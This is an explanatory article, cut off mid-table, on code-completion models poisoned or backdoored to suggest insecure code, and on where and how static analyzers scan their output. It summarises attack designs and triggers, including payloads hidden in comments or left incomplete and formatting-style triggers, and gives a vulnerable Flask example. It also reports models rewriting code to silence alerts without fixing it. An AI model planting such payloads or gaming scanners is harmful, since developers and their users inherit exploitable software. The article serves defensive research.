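# Scanning Generated Code for Vulnerabilities Planted by Poisoned Code-Completion Models

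## How does a poisoned model come to suggest insecure code?

Code completion is an editor feature that suggests how to continue the code a developer is writing. Older tools found possible continuations by analysing the program. For example, if a variable holds a date, the editor lists what a program can do with dates. Newer tools add a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one) and extends the text with likely tokens. The code already in the file is the prompt, and the model's suggested continuation is the completion. GitHub Copilot, one of these newer tools, appeared in June 2021, and such models can now suggest the whole body of a function.

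The makers of a code-completion model usually take a model already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on material closer to the task. That material is mostly files from public GitHub repositories, and nobody vets most of them. Anyone can publish a repository, so an attacker can leave files where the makers of a model will collect them. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, or with the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), so that the model learns behaviour an attacker chose.

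In the attacks covered here, the attacker poisons the model so that it suggests code that works but contains a security hole. A developer who accepts the suggestion carries the hole into their own software, where the attacker can exploit it. The attack therefore depends on developers trusting the model's suggestions. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) assumes that developers accept suggestions with little checking, and cites an earlier experiment in which participants with a code-suggestion model produced more vulnerabilities than participants without one.

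A team that cannot inspect the model can still check the code it writes, either with a static analyzer, which looks for faults in code without running it, or by having a second language model review it. How much either check can catch depends on what the attacker taught the model to write and when the model writes it.

### One changed line in a web page

Flask is a Python framework for building web applications. A typical Flask function takes a value that a visitor submitted, such as a user name, and places it in a page template. The safe way to do this is with Flask's `render_template()`, which by default escapes, or neutralizes, any HTML in the value. A developer can also call Flask's template engine, Jinja2, directly with `jinja2.Template().render()`, which does not escape the value. If a visitor then submits a script instead of a name, the browser may run it. This weakness is called cross-site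 scripting and is listed as CWE-79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

The direct call is the payload, the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and observes that a casual reader would hardly notice the difference. Both versions are valid Python and suit the surrounding code.

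Yan and colleagues also distinguish two designs that writers often conflate. In poisoning without a trigger, the training files pair ordinary web-page code with the payload, so the model tends to suggest the payload to any developer who reaches that point in a Flask function. With a backdoor, the model suggests the payload only when the prompt also contains a trigger, which is text, code or a style that the attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the same model suggests `render_template()`.

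Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, sort triggers into fixed triggers (always the same inserted code or variable name), grammatical triggers (varied at random by a set of rules) and adaptive triggers (shaped to fit the code around them). With 1% of the training data poisoned, all three worked every time. However, that result comes from a model that summarizes code rather than one that completes it.

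The distinction matters most to someone who tests a model before using it. A tester who requests enough Flask pages has a fair chance of seeing the payload if the poisoning is trigger-free, but will see sound code from a backdoored model unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies this as the inherent difficulty of detection, since backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. Checking each completion avoids that particular problem because a backdoored model's payload appears only when the prompt already contains the trigger.

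A poisoned model can suggest ECB, an old encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext. It can also suggest a database query that looks protected but has quotation marks around the placeholder for user input, which on some database systems cancels the protection and allows SQL injection (CWE-89).

### Poisoned files and poisoned downloads

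An attacker can poison training data without access to the model or the company that trains it. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) found that makers of completion models tend to train on popular repositories, as measured by GitHub stars. About 600 stars were enough to place a Python repository among the top 5,000, and fake accounts can award stars. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger note in their general account of adversarial code suggestions that model creators can introduce such suggestions unknowingly.

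The other route is to alter the weights directly, by fine-tuning an existing model on prepared examples. The attacker then offers the model for download or gets it into a product whose maker relies on outside models. Schuster and colleagues note that this is harder to spot than tampering with ordinary software. A file of weights usually lacks the history kept for production code, where common practice is to trace every line to a particular change by a particular developer and have other developers review it.

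People already run weights that strangers have modified. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. This is evidence that people would use a backdoored model, but not that any of these models contains a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that make coding agents issue harmful commands, through both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints.

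### The first demonstration: weak encryption

Schuster and colleagues (USENIX Security 2021) attacked two code-completion systems. One used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters. The other was Pythia, an older design that had been used in Microsoft's Visual Studio. The training data came from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, and the researchers added at least 800 poisoned files to it for each weakness.

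Before the attack, the GPT-2 system never ranked ECB first when a developer had to choose an encryption mode. Afterwards it ranked ECB first in 100% of the test files, whether the attacker had poisoned the training data or the weights. Pythia almost never ranked ECB first, even after the attack. Poisoned data also made the GPT-2 system rank an outdated version of the SSL protocol first in 90.5% of cases, up from 2.2%. Checking general quality would not have revealed the poisoning, because on ordinary completions the GPT-2 models trained on poisoned data had the developer's actual choice among their top five suggestions about 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

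The paper uses "trigger" for the ordinary coding context, such as the place where a developer chooses an encryption mode. Its "targeted attack" is closer to a backdoor in the sense above, since the insecure suggestion also depends on signs that the file belongs to a particular repository or developer. When the researchers altered the weights, the GPT-2 system ranked ECB first in 73.6% of files from the targeted repositories and 0.3% of other files. Poisoning the training data was less precise, with ECB ranked first in 49.5% of targeted files and 22.0% of others.

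Schuster and colleagues tested two methods that a model's makers might use to find poisoned files before training on them. Both look for unusual patterns in how a model represents its training files internally, and the tests gave the defender a generous advantage by supplying samples of the attacker's files. In the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, one method caught 86% of the poisoned files but also flagged 81% of the clean ones. Across all the attacks tested, the lowest false positive rate was 17.8%, so filtering would still discard more than a sixth of the legitimate code.

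Looking for unusual suggestions was no easier a way to detect the poisoning. The clean GPT-2 system already had ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file, and clean models are often almost 100% confident about common code, so neither an insecure suggestion nor a confident one is unusual on its own. A programmer might grow suspicious of a suggestion that was both, but the researchers also produced a version of the attack in which the model's confidence stayed at around 50%. Checking whether the suggested code is secure is separate from checking whether the model behaves oddly, and it is easier for ECB because the mode's name appears in the completion.

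### TrojanPuzzle: hiding the poison in the data

A static analyzer can also find a plain payload in the training files and remove it before training. Aghakhani and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get around that filter. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tested cross-site scripting, SQL injection and two other weaknesses, with 40 unseen prompts for each.

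TrojanPuzzle compares three attacks. The first, taken from Schuster and colleagues, leaves the payload in ordinary code. The second places it in parts of the file that analyzers normally skip, such as comments. The third, also called TrojanPuzzle, leaves part of the payload out of every poisoned file, so the model has to supply the missing part. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 10 (or 50) completions contains the payload.

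| Payload in the training files | 10 completions | 50 completions | 10 completions, 160,000 training files | 10 completions, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary code | 41.88% | 56.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| In comments | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| Never complete | 20.42% | 38.54% | 20.0% | 18.54% |

Every column except the last is for a model with 350 million parameters, and the last is for a larger model with 2.7 billion. The figures are averages over the four weaknesses and three stages of fine-tuning.

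A developer who looks at a single suggestion will see the payload less often than the table implies, because an attack counts as successful if at least one of ten completions is insecure. Some of the weaknesses also occurred without poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the path traversal weakness (CWE-22, which can expose files outside the intended folder) for 12.5% of prompts within ten completions, and the SQL weakness for 2.5%. It never produced the insecure Flask call, which was also the hardest to teach. The researchers attribute this difficulty to the call's rarity. They found it only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload.

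A published rule for Semgrep, a widely used static analyzer, found every file in the training data where the Flask payload appeared in ordinary code. Such tools ignore comments, but a defender who knows the payload can still find it there by searching the full text of each file. That search fails if the payload never appears in full.

Hiding the payload from a filter on the training data does not hide it from a scanner run on the model's output. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote out the specific insecure code in full, and in the Flask example that code is the call the Semgrep rule describes. Aghakhani and colleagues did not evaluate scanning of the finished code, reasoning that an attacker can also teach a model to suggest things that are not insecure. A cloud company, for example, might steer developers towards its own libraries. That is a good reason to want other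 defences too, but it is not evidence that scanning fails when the payload is a vulnerability. The paper's conclusion lists rigorous testing of suggestions before they reach programmers as one of the responses needed. An attacker's obvious next step is to disguise the payload itself, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*.

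Both teams tried to repair the poisoned model with fine-pruning, which removes the parts of the network that stay mostly inactive on clean data and then retrains the rest on clean examples. It was partly successful. In the GPT-2 system of Schuster and colleagues, it cut the rate at which ECB was the top suggestion from 100% to 0%, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points. Aghakhani and colleagues had less success. In their path traversal test, the attack with the payload in ordinary code still worked on 55% of prompts after pruning and ten more rounds of training, down 25 percentage points. Fine-pruning also requires code that the defender knows is clean, and ten poisoned files among 10,000 were enough to weaken the defense.

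### How much poison, and at what price

In the CodeGen experiments, doubling the clean data while keeping the same 160 poisoned files weakened the attacks only slightly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, while 100 were too few. This held even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

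In fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. A larger training set therefore offers less protection than the smaller percentage of poisoned examples suggests, and it gives an attacker more places to plant a file.

The figure of 250 cannot be applied directly to code completion, because none of the backdoors in this study involved insecure code. They made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that a commercial model receives.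 Earlier experiments by Anthropic, cited by Microsoft, give some reason to think they might, because several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

Attackers who alter a model's weights directly do not have to worry about clean data diluting their poisoned examples, and recent demonstrations suggest that they need very little data, time or money. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and modify, in about an hour for less than $100. A fuller account, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), adds that ten training examples were enough to make the model regularly write code open to remote command execution, even on subjects the examples had not covered. Larger models were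 easier to alter than small ones. By the definitions above, this looks more like poisoning without a trigger, since the insecure code appeared across new requests.

Backdoors that activate only under a narrow condition also take little time and computing power to train. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that behaved normally on every other task tested but inserted a potentially malicious payload in 100% of their outputs when asked to change the Linux kernel. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model that adds a malicious script to web pages, which took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one processor to train. One person carried out each of these experiments, and neither shows that anyone has distributed such a model to real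 victims.

Code with a planted vulnerability can also come from a model that was never poisoned. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor placed in the prompt on six recent reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The attacker intercepts the developer's request, or runs a service that rewrites it, and adds a hidden condition without changing the model's weights or training data. The average attack success rate on prompts with the trigger reached 99.34%, and the attack kept most of its effect in 14 of 18 tests against existing defences. The results therefore do not show how hard these models would be to poison.

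## Where is generated code scanned, and what does a scan have to decide?

Whichever route the attacker took, a scanner can look for insecure code in the completion without knowing the trigger, which can be almost impossible to notice. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained models to write vulnerable code when the developer's file follows a particular formatting style, such as the layout produced by Yapf, an automatic Python formatter. A defender who searched the prompts for suspicious words would find none. But the vulnerable code still has to appear in the completion, where a static analyzer can apply the same rules regardless of the trigger.

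The defender needs a description of the payload, or at least of the kind of weakness it introduces. The scan then has to decide whether the code is insecure in the program where it will run. Its accuracy depends partly on how much of the program is available and how long the developer will wait.

### From the editor to the pull request

A scan can run at four points. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

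| Scan point | Code available | Time available | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the editor shows a suggestion | The suggestion and some nearby code | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Block, replace or label the suggestion |
| After the developer accepts it | The open file, sometimes the project | Seconds | Warn or propose a fix |
| At commit or pull request | Anything from the changed lines to the whole repository | Minutes, or hours for a very large repository | Comment, or block the change |
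| Inside a coding agent's loop | Anything from one new line to the whole repository | Milliseconds to minutes | Send the alert back to the agent, or stop it |

In February 2023 GitHub added a filter to Copilot that checks suggestions before the developer sees them. It uses language models to approximate a static analyzer, so it can work on incomplete fragments, and it targets common patterns such as hardcoded passwords, SQL injection and path injection. Copilot replaces any suggestion in which the filter finds one of these patterns. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions still lists a filter that blocks insecure code. According to the card, Copilot builds its prompt from the code around the cursor and snippets from other open tabs, so a filter at this stage probably has little more context than that.

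Once the developer accepts a suggestion, a scanner can analyse it with the rest of the file, which may still be half-written. Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023) note in *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* that many detectors need code that compiles. They trained a model to recognize more than 250 types of vulnerability in code that somebody is still typing. Among commercial tools, Semgrep (2026) advertises Guardian, which scans and fixes AI-generated code in the editor as soon as the AI has written it.

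A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project's shared code. A scan at this stage can draw on the whole repository, but teams often give up some of that context to save time. Full scans with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, can be slow on large projects. GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* describes a mode that is up to ten times faster, partly because it reports only alerts in lines that the developer added or changed. GitLab (2025) proposed analyzing only the changed files and the files that depend on them, up to a set distance along the chain of dependencies. Semgrep can follow data between files in a full scan, but not in one limited to a pull request's changes.

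Scanning code with more context can be worth the extra time. Datadog screens pull requests for malicious changes with a quick check, then examines the flagged ones with more tools and context. On 690 test changes, adding the second step reduced false alarms from 17 to none.

Coding agents, which write and revise code over many steps with little supervision, move the scan earlier again. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes an agent that runs CodeQL on its new code, checks new dependencies against a database of known vulnerabilities, looks for exposed passwords, and tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request. In June 2026 GitHub extended these checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, and they are on by default (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Administrators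 can switch off individual checks, for example if CodeQL analysis is slow (*Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026).

A scanner can also check an agent's code much more often. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) explains how to attach one to an agent's hooks, points before and after each action where other software can intervene. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, went further and ran Semgrep after each line the model completed.

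### What a fragment leaves out

Most static analyzers parse code (work out its grammatical structure) before applying their rules. A fragment that stops in the middle of a function may not parse. If it doesn't, the analyzer raises no alerts, and the code is easy to mistake for clean. Lunghi and colleagues therefore ran Semgrep only when the code written so far was valid. Tran and colleagues joined each completion to its prompt and ran CodeQL on the combined file.

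Broken code can make a defence look successful. When Tran and colleagues applied a method that steers a model towards secure code, the attack success rate fell to about 20%, mainly because the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. A scanner should therefore report "could not analyse" separately from "found nothing".

Even if generated code parses, a scanner may be unable to judge it without the rest of the program. Suppose a completion builds a database query from one of a function's arguments. If the argument always comes from a fixed list, the query may be harmless, but if it comes from a web form in another file, an attacker may be able to inject SQL. Taint analysis can trace untrusted input from its source, such as the form, to a dangerous operation, such as the query. Semgrep's *Feature definitions* describes a version that does this across any number of files, though Trail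 of Bits, a security company, notes that Semgrep's free edition cannot track data between files.

Two studies of real vulnerabilities suggest that a flaw often can't be identified from the function alone. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), identifying the flaw required context from outside the function for all 151 vulnerable functions examined. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), which used a language model as the judge, found a lower share, 99 of 138 functions (71.7%). In 60% of those cases the missing evidence was in another function that the vulnerable function called, and in 19% it was in checks made by the calling code.

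Neither figure applies directly to planted payloads, because the attacker chooses the weakness. The examples in both studies are C-style memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer. The ECB and Jinja2 payloads described earlier are visible in the completion itself. SQL injection and path traversal depend more on where the input comes from, so a scan before display is less reliable for them.

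### CodeShield: a filter that runs before display

Meta's CodeShield is a static-analysis filter for code written by language models. Meta released it with its Llama 3 models and later built it into LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for AI agents. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) say in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta uses the framework in production.

CodeShield gets its rules from the Insecure Code Detector, an earlier tool that Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues built to test language models (*Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, 2023). The detector has rules for about 189 patterns, covering 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. Some are Semgrep rules, some use a similar tool for C and C++, and others are regular expressions, which match text without parsing it. Bhatt and colleagues designed the detector to work on incomplete code. It looks for insecure practices without proving that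 an attacker could exploit them, so it may flag a risky call that no attacker can reach.

A scan with CodeShield goes as follows:

1. The application sends the model's output to CodeShield before showing it to the developer.
2. CodeShield runs a quick check for suspicious patterns, which takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds none, the code passes.
3. If the quick check finds something, CodeShield runs a fuller static analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds.
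4. The application decides what to do with the result. Meta's README for CodeShield suggests blocking the code or showing the developer a warning.

When an agent writes insecure code, CodeShield blocks it until the agent has fixed it and the new version passes, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the LlamaFirewall work. The summary's example is a database query that inserts an unchecked value directly into the command text.

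The quick check keeps the filter fast. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 90% of scans need only this check, and most scans finish in under 70 milliseconds. Meta's *CodeShield* page also gives 90%, and says the other 10% can take more than 300 milliseconds. Meta's README reports better latency, with about 99% of requests finishing within 70 milliseconds. But the fuller analysis never runs on code that the quick check has passed, so it cannot catch a payload that the quick check missed.

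Bhatt and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy by comparing its alerts with hand labels for 50 completions per language. The detector caught 79% of the insecure completions, and 96% of its alerts were correct. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* repeats both figures, as does *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, so CodeShield's published accuracy still appears to come from the 2023 labelling.

The 79% is probably inflated because of how Bhatt and colleagues chose the test prompts. They used the detector to find insecure lines in open-source code, then asked models to complete the code leading up to those lines or to write something similar. The labelled completions therefore come from situations that the detector's rules already covered, so the test measures little of the detector's performance on weaknesses for which it has no rule. The models were also not poisoned, whereas Tran and colleagues report that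 their attack withstands CodeShield.

### Missed payloads and false alarms

The 79% is the detector's recall, the share of vulnerable completions that it flags. The 96% is its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how common insecure code is. The false positive rate is a separate measure, the share of harmless completions that the detector flags.

In the tests by Bhatt and colleagues, models suggested insecure code about 30% of the time. If the labelled sample had the same proportion, the detector's recall of 79% and precision of 96% would imply a false positive rate of about 1.4%. If only one completion in 1,000 were insecure, the same detector would flag 79 of the 100 insecure completions in a set of 100,000, along with about 1,400 sound ones. Only about 5% of its alerts would be correct.

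High recall can also be almost useless if the false positive rate is just as high. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit, another analyzer for Python, on working programs written by three language models, and used separate methods to judge whether the programs were secure. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag the solutions, the tools flagged 93.8% of the insecure programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The published figures imply that they also flagged about 86% of its secure programs.

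On another set of tasks, SecEvalPlus, recall was only 4.2% to 5.6% across the three models, because many of the weaknesses in those tasks have no pattern that an analyzer can match. A defender therefore can't assume that a detector's recall on one kind of vulnerability will hold for another.

### What happens when the tool tries again

Recall also affects how often a payload reaches the developer, but the size of the effect depends on what the tool does after an alert. Let *p* be the attack success rate per attempt (the probability that a completion to a triggered prompt contains the payload), and let *r* be the scanner's recall. The probability that the model writes the payload and the scanner misses it in one attempt is *p*(1 − *r*).

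Suppose that *p* and *r* are both 0.9 and that the scanner never flags clean code. This value of *p* is realistic for a strong attack. When Tran and colleagues generated one completion for each prompt on real code in the trigger style, their poisoned model wrote the intended input-validation weakness 90.9% of the time and the intended SQL injection weakness 35.3% of the time. If the tool shows nothing after an alert, then out of 100 triggered requests, the developer receives a payload in 9, clean code in 10 and nothing in the 81 that raise an alert.

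If the tool generates a new completion instead, the 81 blocked requests get another chance, and they divide in the same proportions. About 7 more produce a payload that the scanner misses, about 8 produce clean code, and the other 66 go round again. When this continues until something passes, the total share of requests that end in a payload is:

*p*(1 − *r*) × (1 + *pr* + (*pr*)² + …) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

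With both values at 0.9, this is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47%. If the tool stops after *N* attempts, the share is multiplied by 1 − (*pr*)^*N*. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the equivalent result for correct answers, that the success rate levels off at the precision of the check as the number of attempts grows.

| Attack success *p* | Recall *r* | Payload after one attempt | Up to five attempts | Until something passes |
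|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.0% | 30.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 18.9% | 53.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The scanner is just as accurate on the fifth attempt as on the first. After a single attempt, 9 of the 19 completions that pass (47%) already contain the payload. A tool that stops after an alert leaves 81 requests unanswered, while a tool that retries eventually answers them with code that contains the payload at the same rate. Retrying does little harm when insecure code is an occasional accident, as the last row shows. False alarms raise the share of passing completions that contain the payload, because they remove clean ones. If the scanner also flagged 20% of clean code, that share would rise from 47% to 53%.

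The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, with the same chance each time that the code contains the payload and that the scanner catches it. Real attempts are likely to be correlated, which could raise or lower the result. If the model always writes a given payload in the same words, a rule-based scanner will either catch it every time or miss it every time. Retrying then cannot get a caught payload past the scanner, and the share stays at 9%. But if 90% of triggered prompts always produce the payload, in wording that varies enough for the scanner to miss one version in ten, retrying will eventually let it through for all of them, and the share rises to 90%.

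Iyengar measured strong correlations of this kind, though on mathematics problems. One small model solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts, but the solve rates measured for individual problems gave only 61%. Checkers also tended to make the same mistakes. On one test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

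Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied generating programs repeatedly until one passes a limited set of tests. They gave credit for correct programs and subtracted a penalty for faulty ones that passed. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when generating more was free. When the penalty was larger than the credit, the best number for a weak model could be zero. They note that the penalty may be especially high in security-sensitive software.

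When agents repeat a request, they usually pass the alert back to the model too. This may help if the vulnerability was accidental. In the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, the software deleted the flagged code, added the analyzer's warning to the prompt and let the model continue. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Neither of the other two models improved significantly.

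The feedback can also lead the model to write code that avoids alerts without being safer. Across the analyzer-guided methods on RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but security improved significantly in only two according to the separate security judge. None of these models was poisoned. A poisoned model might respond to a warning about one form of the payload by producing another form that the scanner misses.

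What the tool does when it runs out of attempts also matters. In the version that put warnings in the prompt, Lunghi and colleagues allowed five rollbacks. If the alert remained, they switched off the analyzer and let the model finish. That was reasonable in an experiment that needed complete programs to test, but a deployed tool that did the same would give the user the code it had just flagged.

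The calculation supports a low limit on retries, after which the tool withholds the code and alerts a person. Another option is to send the request to a different model after the first alert. If that model does not share the backdoor, it is much less likely to write the payload, and the overall share in the example stays close to 9%.

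## Which planted vulnerabilities do static analyzers catch?

A static analyzer's recall, which the retry calculation took as given, depends on whether somebody has written a rule for the weakness and on how much of the program that rule can examine.

### Three kinds of rule

The Flask function below is a variant of the earlier example. It shows visitors a page with their name and some data from another server.

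```python
@app.route("/profile")
def profile():
    name = request.args.get("name")
    data = requests.get(API_URL, verify=False).json()
    return jinja2.Template(PAGE).render(name=name, data=data)
```

The first line of the body reads the name from the web request. The second fetches the data with the certificate check turned off (CWE-295), so an attacker on the network could pose as the other server. The third fills in the page by calling Jinja2 directly, which leaves the name unescaped.

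Pattern matching can find the third line. The analyzer parses the file into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the code fit together, and compares each part of the tree with a pattern such as "any call to `render` on a `jinja2.Template`". Spacing and line breaks don't affect the match because the tree leaves them out. The pattern also doesn't include the code's purpose, so the analyzer would flag the same call in a script that fills in a configuration file, where no browser is involved.

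Detecting the flaw in the second line requires checking a constant value. Calling `requests.get` is normal, and only the setting `False` makes it insecure here. The rule finds the call, reads the setting and raises an alert if the value is unsafe. Similar rules catch cryptographic keys that are too short and web applications left in debug mode. These rules work best when the value is written in the code. If the setting came from a separate configuration file, the analyzer could not tell whether the certificate check was on.

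Taint analysis reaches the third line from the other end, starting with the visitor's input. Marquer, Bianculli and Briand (2026), in *SAGA*, describe an injection vulnerability as untrusted data that travels from a source, where it enters the program, to a sink, where the program does something sensitive with it, without proper sanitization or validation on the way. In the example, the analysis goes as follows:

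1. The analyzer marks `name` as tainted, because `request.args` is on its list of sources.
2. It follows the mark through the program. Any value built from a tainted value becomes tainted too.
3. It removes the mark if the value passes through a sanitizer, such as a function that escapes HTML.
4. It raises an alert if a value that is still tainted reaches a sink, which here is the page that Flask sends to the browser.

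*PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) shows how the second step crosses from one function to another. In its example, a Flask function inserts a user ID into an SQL query. When the program passes the query to the database function, the analyzer transfers the mark from the caller's variable to that function's first parameter. The analyzer summarizes once how a function handles tainted input and reuses the summary at later calls, which keeps the work manageable.

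Taint analysis can tell a dangerous call from a harmless one, but it misses a vulnerability if it fails to recognize any step in the data's path from source to sink. The analyzer needs good lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers, and it has to determine which function each call will run. In Python, this is often unknown until the program runs. Gu and colleagues found that for programs built on the web frameworks Flask or Django, their analyzer had to rely mostly on its less precise ways of resolving calls.

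The 2024 paper by Yan and colleagues on disguised payloads sorts the rules for 247 vulnerabilities into much the same three kinds, though the boundaries are not sharp. It classifies the Jinja2 rule as data flow because the tools, particularly Semgrep, find that call by tracking how data moves.

All three kinds of rule have trouble detecting missing code. *SPLASH* (2026) observes that analyzers are good at flagging dangerous code, but a missing check on a user's input or permissions often leaves no pattern to match.

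### Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL

Bandit is the simplest of these tools. It parses a Python file and runs a set of plugins over the syntax tree, so it can match patterns and read constants but cannot track data flow. Semgrep's rules resemble the code they match, with blanks for the parts that may vary. Semgrep can also trace taint, but most of its openly available security rules only match patterns.

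CodeQL converts the program into a relational database and runs its rules as queries on that database, so it can follow tainted data across functions. This takes time and, for some languages, requires complete code. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) points out that CodeQL needs C and C++ code that compiles, which rules out most isolated functions, while Semgrep works on the source text without a build.

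An analyzer may lack a rule even if it is capable of expressing it. Yan and colleagues listed 15 Python vulnerabilities and noted which of five analyzers had a rule for each. Semgrep and CodeQL had rules for all 15, which is unsurprising for Semgrep because the list appears to use its rule names. Bandit lacked rules for five, including path traversal, unescaped input in a web response, and two settings that turn off protection against forged requests. All five tools had rules for the direct Jinja2 call and the disabled certificate check.

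Bandit's and Semgrep's rules overlap heavily. Lunghi and colleagues note that both tools cover the patterns that dominated their tests, such as running text as code or passing a command to the system shell. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 samples of AI-written Python, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others.

### Replaying the early attacks

Yan and colleagues also repeated the three attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues had compared, this time running detectors on the output. They used the smaller CodeGen model, the same proportion of poisoned files, and the direct Jinja2 call as the payload. They generated ten completions for each of 40 prompts containing a trigger phrase, 400 in all.

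After three rounds of training, the attack that leaves the payload in ordinary code produced 154 insecure completions, the attack that hides it in comments produced 32, and the attack that never shows it in full produced 45. Static analysis could detect all of them. It could also detect all the insecure completions when Yan and colleagues used code instead of a phrase to trigger the first two attacks, and when they repeated all three attacks with a later design that uses the surrounding code as the trigger.

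These figures are shares of completions, so they are lower than the per-prompt rates given earlier for the same attacks. The 154 insecure completions, for example, came from 21 of the 40 prompts. Without the trigger phrase, the three models produced seven, zero and one insecure completions.

The replication confirms that hiding a payload in the training data does not hide it in the output. However, it is a narrow test of scanning, because all three attacks trained the model to produce the same well-known call, and every analyzer in the study had a rule for it. The models date from 2022 and are tiny by current standards, but that matters little here because the rules match code regardless of which model wrote it.

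### Ordinary formatting as a trigger

Tran and colleagues provide a more demanding case, with larger models, five weaknesses and a trigger that developers supply. Many projects run an automatic formatter on all their code. Of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, excluding those that hold no code or take no contributions, 68% require a particular style. If a model's backdoor is tied to one formatter's layout, everyday work with that formatter will trigger it, without the attacker altering a prompt.

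In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model, and the layout produced by Yapf. They poisoned a separate copy of the model for each weakness. They then removed a function from each test file, asked the model to write it, and ran CodeQL on the result. They generated one completion per prompt, and the attack success rate is the share of completions in which CodeQL found the intended weakness.

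| Weakness | Test files | Poisoned model, Yapf layout | Poisoned model, no set layout | Clean model, Yapf layout | Clean model, no set layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | Real | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Input validation (CWE-20) | AI-written | 94.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Real | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | AI-written | 87.6% | 12.8% | 15.7% | 29.3% |
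| OS command injection (CWE-78) | Real | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | AI-written | 93.0% | 24.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Real | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
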